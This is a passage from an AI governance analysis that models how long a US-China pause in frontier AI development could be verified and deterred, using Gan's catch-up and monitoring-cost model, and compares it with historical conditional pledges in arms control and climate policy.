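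Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control. In his reported remarks, Xi did not propose a limit on training or offer to admit inspectors.

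Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also said American companies needed to keep their technological lead. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

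The incident channel could help a future pause a little. If an American agency saw a suspicious burst of activity at a Chinese data centre, it could ask about it before concluding that China had cheated. But a government that was cheating would not use the channel to report itself, and the two sides have no agreement that lets either inspect the other.

### Why a halted leader is not caught at once

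If the two governments did agree to a pause, each would need to know how much time it had to respond should the other secretly resume development. Gan's model, published in November 2026, estimates this time for a leader and a follower six months behind.

If the leader stopped and the follower kept its speed, the leader would lose its lead after six months, in line with the estimate by Scher and colleagues for an American pause. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up because it slows down. It progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning of the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so once the leader stops making discoveries, the follower learns less from it as the gap shrinks.

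A simplified version of the model makes this concrete. Call the leader's head start 100 points. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, of which 13.3 come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would draw level in six months. But diffusion shrinks with the gap, so after six months 31 points remain and diffusion adds only 4.1 points a month. The rest takes another six months. In general:

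catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, *δ* is 0.133 and *u* is 3.92, which gives 12 months.

However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement and worked backwards to find how much of the follower's progress must depend on diffusion. In the full model, this share is 81 percent at the start, but nobody has measured it. If the follower depended entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 6.0 months instead of 12.

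### How the window shrinks

Companies can keep installing chips for their customers during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that broke the agreement after one year could therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the start, or four times as fast if it broke the agreement after two years. In the simplified example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

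Anyone who compared the two countries' best models would find the same gap as on the first day, even though the leader now has less than half as long to react to a breach.

A secret advance of this kind is a breakout, and the response window is the time the other side has to answer it before it becomes decisive. Gan measures the leader's time to respond as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, which seems safe because catching up initially takes 12 months. One year into the pause, the follower breaks out and overtakes the leader in less than nine months. Inspectors find the breach after ten months, which meets the treaty's standard, but the follower is already ahead.

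### What deterrence costs

Monitoring must make cheating a worse bet than complying, even if it misses some breaches, and its burden must be one both countries will accept. To calculate that burden, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for control over what follows. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, and a country that breaks out successfully takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

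| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody answers in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. If monitors detect a breakout in time, the other country prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible.

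A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection until the window closes and 1.0 if it does not. Let *q* be its chance of escaping. Compliance is at least as good when:

3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to *q* ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.68, which is close to the two-thirds limit calculated earlier for a promise between two developers without false alarms.

Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance that none arrives during a window of *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is about 2.718. This falls to 0.68 when *mw* reaches 0.383, so the minimum rate is:

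*m* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

With a 12-month window, monitors need only produce 0.0319 findings a month during a breach to deter cheating, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, they would discover 32 percent of breakouts in time.

Each country will accept monitoring only if it loses no more from being monitored than it gains from the agreement. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27 times *m*, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, the shortest window in which monitoring still deters a breakout is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this critical window 18.9 months into the pause.

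| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed each month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After two years, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that both countries would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0.

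### Making a pause last longer

The limit of 18.9 months moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month at which both can gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
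| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. The same cut lowers the 10 percent chance assumed in the payoffs to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and both countries are willing to pay slightly more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. Inspectors could probably check how much computing power a country used for safety research, but Cotra's criticism of safety audits suggests they would find it much harder to tell whether both countries had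 learned the same amount.

Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months has a different cause in this case, because Gan's pause is planned to last 36 months and a breakout after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

None of these changes would be enough for the five-year pause in Plan A. By the end of that pause, the same calculation puts the follower's own research at 32 times its speed at the start, and the follower would catch up in roughly a month. Deterrence would then take about seven times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins when models can first automate machine learning engineering, much earlier in AI's development than Plan A's, which begins when models match top human experts.

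An agreement could also limit the growth of computing power. If the follower's computing power stopped growing, its catch-up time would stay at 12 months and there would be no closing date in the model. But the countries would also have to give up new data centres for ordinary customers, which would make the pause much more expensive.

Chip restrictions lengthen the window by slowing the follower. If the follower's own research runs a quarter slower, its catch-up time rises from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the diffusion of the leader's methods raises it to 14.9 months, so protecting those methods better might lengthen the window more than the chip rules that China objected to in November. Plan A's transparent research would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also shorten the window by giving the follower more to learn from.

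A covert project on smuggled chips could gain on open projects during a pause, when the open projects stand still. Rodriguez and Cox report that such a project could not keep pace with open ones, which may be true while the open ones are advancing. In Gan's example, the follower's own research needs only 1.7 percent as much computing power as the leader's. If 99 percent of the world's relevant computing power is in declarable data centres, the other 1 percent could be about as much as the follower needs, though a cheat would have to gather much of it undetected.

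### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is equally arbitrary. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, a joint pause would be worth 5.2, a breakout 8.0 and a race 2.8. The critical window would rise to 8.7 months and the limit would fall to just under a year. A government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world would therefore have much less time than the headline figure.

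The risks in the payoff table are also lower than those in the simulation that supplies the catch-up times. In the simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies to a middle range of risk.

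The two countries may also disagree about who would win. If a race would give the leader 55 percent of the control instead of half, the limit falls to 10.8 months, because the follower gains less from a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. In Gan's model, the follower is then the one reluctant to pause. In the autumn of 2026, however, it was the president of the country usually regarded as the leader who publicly resisted restrictions. A lower estimate of the danger would explain that better than a larger expected share of control.

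Even when all the conditions hold, the countries may not cooperate, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each expects the other to cheat, the payoff from pausing is below 1.0, since monitors may miss the breach, and both do better by racing from the start. Monitoring makes it reasonable to comply if the rival does, but it doesn't give either country a reason to expect that the rival will. Small first steps, like those in Scher and colleagues' staged version, might provide that reason.

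Deterrence also doesn't guarantee that a breakout would fail. At the minimum rate of monitoring, an attempt would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even at the highest rate both countries were willing to pay for, a breakout launched on the first day would succeed 51 percent of the time. To bring that down to 10 percent, they would need 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times their maximum. These success rates may be acceptable if governments weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes. But a leader who misjudged the odds or cared only about winning might attempt a breakout anyway, and it would probably succeed.

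The model assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false alarms, which were as damaging as missed cheating in the earlier calculation for two developers. Real intelligence about a secret project would be uncertain, and governments would argue over whether it justified restarting. On the other hand, Gan considers only one round of decisions at a time. Countries that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by breaking it.

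Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the simulation, even if the leader notices nothing and waits the full 36 months, it still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. This is because the leader has much more computing power and the follower can no longer learn from it after overtaking. Passing the leader therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary advantage at once, for example in a cyberattack that disables the leader's data centres.

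When two countries have equal capability and computing power, how long a pause can hold depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the first 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can hold for 12.4 months. If six months' worth is enough, the pause cannot begin.

A pause could also hold for its full length and still fail to prevent a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in a race. This assumes that the danger ends as soon as one country reaches the most advanced level, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop anyone else's from causing harm. If both countries' programmes run to completion, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent, compared with 99 percent in a race. Most of the added risk comes from the follower, because Gan assumes it learns about safety at half the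 leader's normal rate and eventually builds the same dangerous systems.

The second case is more relevant under Plan A, which recommends that several companies in several countries continue towards superintelligence after the restart. The first to reach it would not automatically protect everyone from the others. The two governments would need to agree on both the pause and the safeguards to follow it, and to keep checking those safeguards until both had finished.

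## What happened to conditional pledges in arms control and climate policy

Governments made promises that depended on what their rivals did long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Five such promises, about battleship guns, short-range nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and greenhouse gases, are old enough for their outcomes to be known.

### Battleship guns

Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty in London on 25 March 1936. Article 4, as printed in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the other parties to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to agree to it by 1 April 1937.

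The 14-inch limit depended on agreement from Japan and Italy. In May 1936, Davis told American senators that neither had signed (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Japan refused in March 1937, Italy had not agreed by the deadline, and the limit rose. The 14-inch limit had never been legally binding, because the treaty could not take effect until every signatory ratified it and France did so only in June 1937, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936).

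Britain lost the most from this because it had acted as if the limit would hold. It had pressed for smaller guns largely to save money, and it gave 14-inch guns to the two battleships of its 1936 programme, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The Americans, who distrusted Japan and had asked for the escape clause, designed their next battleships to take guns of either size and chose 16-inch guns after the deadline. The ten guns of a new British battleship fired about 7 tonnes of shells at once, while the nine guns of its American counterpart fired about 11 tonnes.

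The three signatories could check on each other. The treaty's preamble, transcribed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, provides for an exchange of information on naval construction. Each country had to give the others details of a new ship, including its guns, at least four months before starting to build it. Japan had no such duty. It was building the battleship *Yamato* with 18.1-inch guns and kept their size secret for most of the Second World War. In 1938 the signatories asked Japan whether it was exceeding their limit of 35,000 tons for a battleship. Japan refused to say, and they took the refusal as sufficient reason to raise the limit to 45,000 tons, without proof of what Japan was building.

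### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove the rest from surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that Bush intended to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, and only invited it to take similar steps.

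Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded eight days later by promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, withdraw tactical weapons from ships and take heavy bombers and 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, followed with his own the next day. Bush's offer appealed to Moscow because it took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016).

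Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes these promises as politically binding and non-verifiable. The two governments agreed to discuss their progress, which the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* described as a way for the United States to track the Soviet cuts. But neither had to exchange data or admit inspectors. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* says Gorbachev also proposed talks on a binding and verifiable treaty. The United States was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

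American officials later complained that Russia had not made all the promised cuts, which Russia denied. Without inspections, neither side could settle the matter. The United States, for its part, had promised to keep tactical weapons off ships only in "normal circumstances", implicitly reserving the right to put them back in a crisis, as the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* explains.

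### Why an earlier Soviet offer failed

In 1985, Gorbachev pledged that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the moratorium several times, although the United States carried out more than 20 tests over 19 months. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium after an American test in February 1987.

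Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the American refusal. Some officials believed the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusually large number of tests just before stopping. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint halt would have hindered the United States more. American officials also remembered a Soviet moratorium that began in 1958 and ended abruptly three years later. Finally, Gorbachev made the offer public a day after writing to President Reagan, which made it look like propaganda.

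By 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising. The Soviet Union was in an economic crisis, and one of its officials estimated that matching Bush's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before speaking on television. The two men had also just cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. So much differed between 1985 and 1991 that it is impossible to say what decided the outcome, and Bidgood and Revill warn against generalising from the three cases they compare. But the American suspicion in 1985 would apply equally to an AI developer that offered to pause the week after it finished training its best model.

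A country can promise to match a rival's restraint and then secretly break the promise. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, since they had little military value to a country with a large nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union then stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention banning biological ones. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

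### The American law on nuclear tests

Gorbachev declared another test moratorium in October 1991 as part of his reply to Bush, and Yeltsin continued it. This time some members of Congress wanted to match it. Von Hippel (2019) recounts in *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* that Democrats and Republicans introduced a bill to stop American tests for a year. The House passed it easily. To win over the Senate, sponsors shortened the halt to nine months but added an end to all testing after 1996 and a mandate to negotiate a test-ban treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Bush signed the bill in October 1992, very reluctantly according to von Hippel.

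The law prohibits underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". A test by any other country therefore ends the prohibition. If eight other countries each had an independent 2 percent chance of testing in any year, the chance that at least one would test within ten years would be about 80 percent.

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Their tests ended the prohibition, but the United States did not test. President Clinton instead imposed sanctions on both countries, and each then announced a moratorium that it has kept. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and the United States did not test in response to those either. According to the notes to the U.S. Code (2018), Congress rewrote the section in 2013. It kept the release clause and the 1996 date, and both are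 still in the current text, so the prohibition has had no legal effect since 1998.

The release clause allowed the United States to resume testing, but the country had technical and strategic reasons not to. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests, against China's 45, and could maintain its warheads with that data, laboratory experiments and computer simulation. A new round of testing would have helped its rivals more than it helped the United States.

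Bidgood and Revill wrote in August 2026 that the United States had kept to its testing moratorium since 1992. But its position had become less certain. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests on an equal basis with other countries because of their testing programmes. American officials have accused Russia and China of carrying out nuclear explosions too small for outsiders to detect reliably. A condition based on tests of that size would be much harder to check than the condition that India and Pakistan triggered.

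### A treaty that needs 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power plants or research reactors. The negotiators wanted every state capable of building a bomb to join. India objected to being on the list and refused to sign.

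The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. If each independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would is 41 percent. The real odds were worse, because the list included the states with the strongest reasons to refuse. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was only putting itself in the same position as the United States and would not test unless the Americans did. That left nine of the 44 states outstanding, namely China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

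The treaty has worked better than might be expected of one that is not yet in force. Its signatories built a worldwide network of monitoring stations that detect shock waves and radioactive particles, and the network has picked up all six North Korean tests. Most states that had been testing stopped without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The last confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017, according to the National Security Journal. However, no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, and inspectors might be needed to settle a dispute about a very small explosion.

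The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, used a lower threshold. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 55 states, including developed countries that together produced 55 percent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36 percent, refused in 2001, the remaining developed countries had 64 percent with Russia and 47 percent without it, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified. Russia did so in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in 2005 but placed no limit on the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

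A threshold weighted by size could suit AI better than a count of signatures, because a pause covering most of the world's advanced chips would matter more than one covering most companies. But Kyoto's lower threshold let the treaty take effect without the United States, then the largest emitter, and gave Russia the same bargaining power that each of the 44 required states has over the test ban.

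### The European Union's offer to cut emissions further

In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. It offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries made "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contributed adequately. The EU started on the 20 percent cut without waiting for other countries to respond. The Council of the European Union (2009), which represents the member governments, noted that legislation for that cut had been agreed in December 2008.

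Europe never defined "comparable" in its offer. Yadav reports a plan to divide the effort among developed countries according to their emissions, economic output and population, but those countries never agreed on a formula. The choice of starting year also affected whose offer looked larger. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level, or only about 4 percent from their 1990 level. Measured from 2005, Europe's unconditional cut was 14 percent, smaller than the American one, and its 30 percent cut would have been about 25 percent.

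Other governments attached conditions too. Australia offered a 5 percent cut, which it would raise to as much as 25 percent under an ambitious global deal, and Norway would go from 30 to 40 percent. Each government could hold back its higher offer while it waited for the others. In the laboratory experiments with conditional contributions, a computer resolved this kind of deadlock. Nobody at Copenhagen had that job, and a condition as vague as Europe's would have made it impossible to do.

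The European Union held back its higher target when the conference opened, hoping to push others to offer more, according to a summary of a report by Chaffin and Harvey. In January 2010 it decided neither to raise its cut alone nor to withdraw the offer, although some member countries wanted to, EUobserver reported. A later European Commission communication found that the conditions had "not yet been met", according to a summary by EUbusiness. The Union's chief climate negotiator still refused to drop the offer or relax its conditions before the next major conference, in Durban (Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*).

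The European Union never adopted the 30 percent target for 2020. Its emissions fell by more than 30 percent anyway, partly because of the pandemic. This suggests that the extra cut was less of a sacrifice than it had seemed in 2007, and that withholding it would have put little pressure on other countries.

No study appears to have isolated the offer's effect on other countries' pledges. Isolating it would be difficult because those countries also faced a recession, elections and pressure from their own voters, and nobody can observe what they would have pledged without the offer. There is some reason to expect a small effect, since the extra 10 percentage points came to about 0.56 billion tonnes a year, or roughly 1 percent of the world's emissions. A government that did not already want to cut its own emissions would hardly have changed its energy policy in return for a reduction of that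 size.

### What the five cases have in common

| Pledge | Condition | Could others see compliance? | Who had to act | Who moved before a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-inch guns, 1936 | Precise, with a deadline | Ships, yes; gun size, not always | Japan and Italy | Britain, which ordered 14-inch guns | No match; the limit rose |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | None, only an invitation | Partly | The Soviet Union | The United States | Matched in eight days, with later disputes |
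| American test law, 1992 | Precise | Yes, except for very small tests | Every other state | The United States | Others tested; the United States did not |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | Precise | Yes, except for very small tests | 44 states | Most states that had been testing | Not in force, but tests became rare |
| European emissions cut, 2007 | Vague | Yes, but years later | An undefined group | The European Union, with its 20 percent cut | No match; the target stayed at 20 percent |

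A clear condition didn't lead others to match the commitment in any of these cases, but it did settle what would happen if they didn't. In April 1937 every navy knew that the gun limit was now 16 inches, whereas European governments were still arguing in 2010 about whether to keep their offer open. The fixed fallback also meant that guns were still limited after the lower limit lapsed, and the minimum in OpenAI's release clause serves the same purpose.

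The pledge that was matched quickly needed a response from only one rival, which could act on one leader's decision. Europe's pledge needed a response from dozens of governments, some of which had to get laws through divided parliaments. A pledge among two or three leading AI companies would be closer to the first case, as long as companies outside the group were too far behind to matter.

Moving first has a mixed record. The Soviet Union matched Bush's cuts, and the United States matched the Soviet test moratorium of 1991 a year later. But other governments did not match Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985 or Europe's 20 percent emissions cut, and Britain ended up with smaller guns than its rivals. The successes also don't prove that moving first caused the match. Governments tend to act alone when they give up little by doing so, and a step that is easy for one side is often easy for the other.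 Bush gave up weapons that his own navy partly wanted to be rid of, and Gorbachev needed to save money. They might have reached the same result through a treaty, although it would have taken longer.

Even so, the European Union cut its emissions by 20 percent although nobody met its condition, and the United States stopped testing although others did not. If either had made its whole effort conditional, it would have had a reason to do nothing. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic also acted first when it promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI then matched the promise.

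### Differences between these cases and AI

A pause in AI training would probably be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban or a limit on battleships. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from other continents, and a battleship spends years in a shipyard, but a training run looks much like ordinary work in a data centre. Biological weapons may be the closer comparison, since the laboratories that make them also do legitimate research. The Soviet Union violated the treaty banning them on a large scale for two decades. However, AI training needs chips that inspectors could count.

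Naval rivals also had much more time to react. The first American battleship with the new 16-inch guns took about three and a half years to build, so a navy that learned of a breach could start responding before the other side's ship was ready. The response window in Gan's model starts at only 12 months.

Some differences between companies and states make a company's conditional pledge more reliable, and others make it less so. A government can force a company to keep a promise, by law or through the courts, while no one could have forced Japan to accept a 14-inch limit on naval guns. But companies can lose their investors and staff within months, and competition law limits what they may promise each other, a constraint Bush and Gorbachev did not face. A company can also be bought by an owner who never made the promise.

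The most important difference between these pledges and an AI pause may be what each side was giving up. Gorbachev and Bush cut weapons that neither country was still racing to improve, and the United States stopped testing after it had most of the data it needed. In 1985, when it was still in the middle of its build-up, the United States refused to match a Soviet moratorium. AI developers would have to pause while their technology is improving quickly and each expects the next model to be worth far more than the last.
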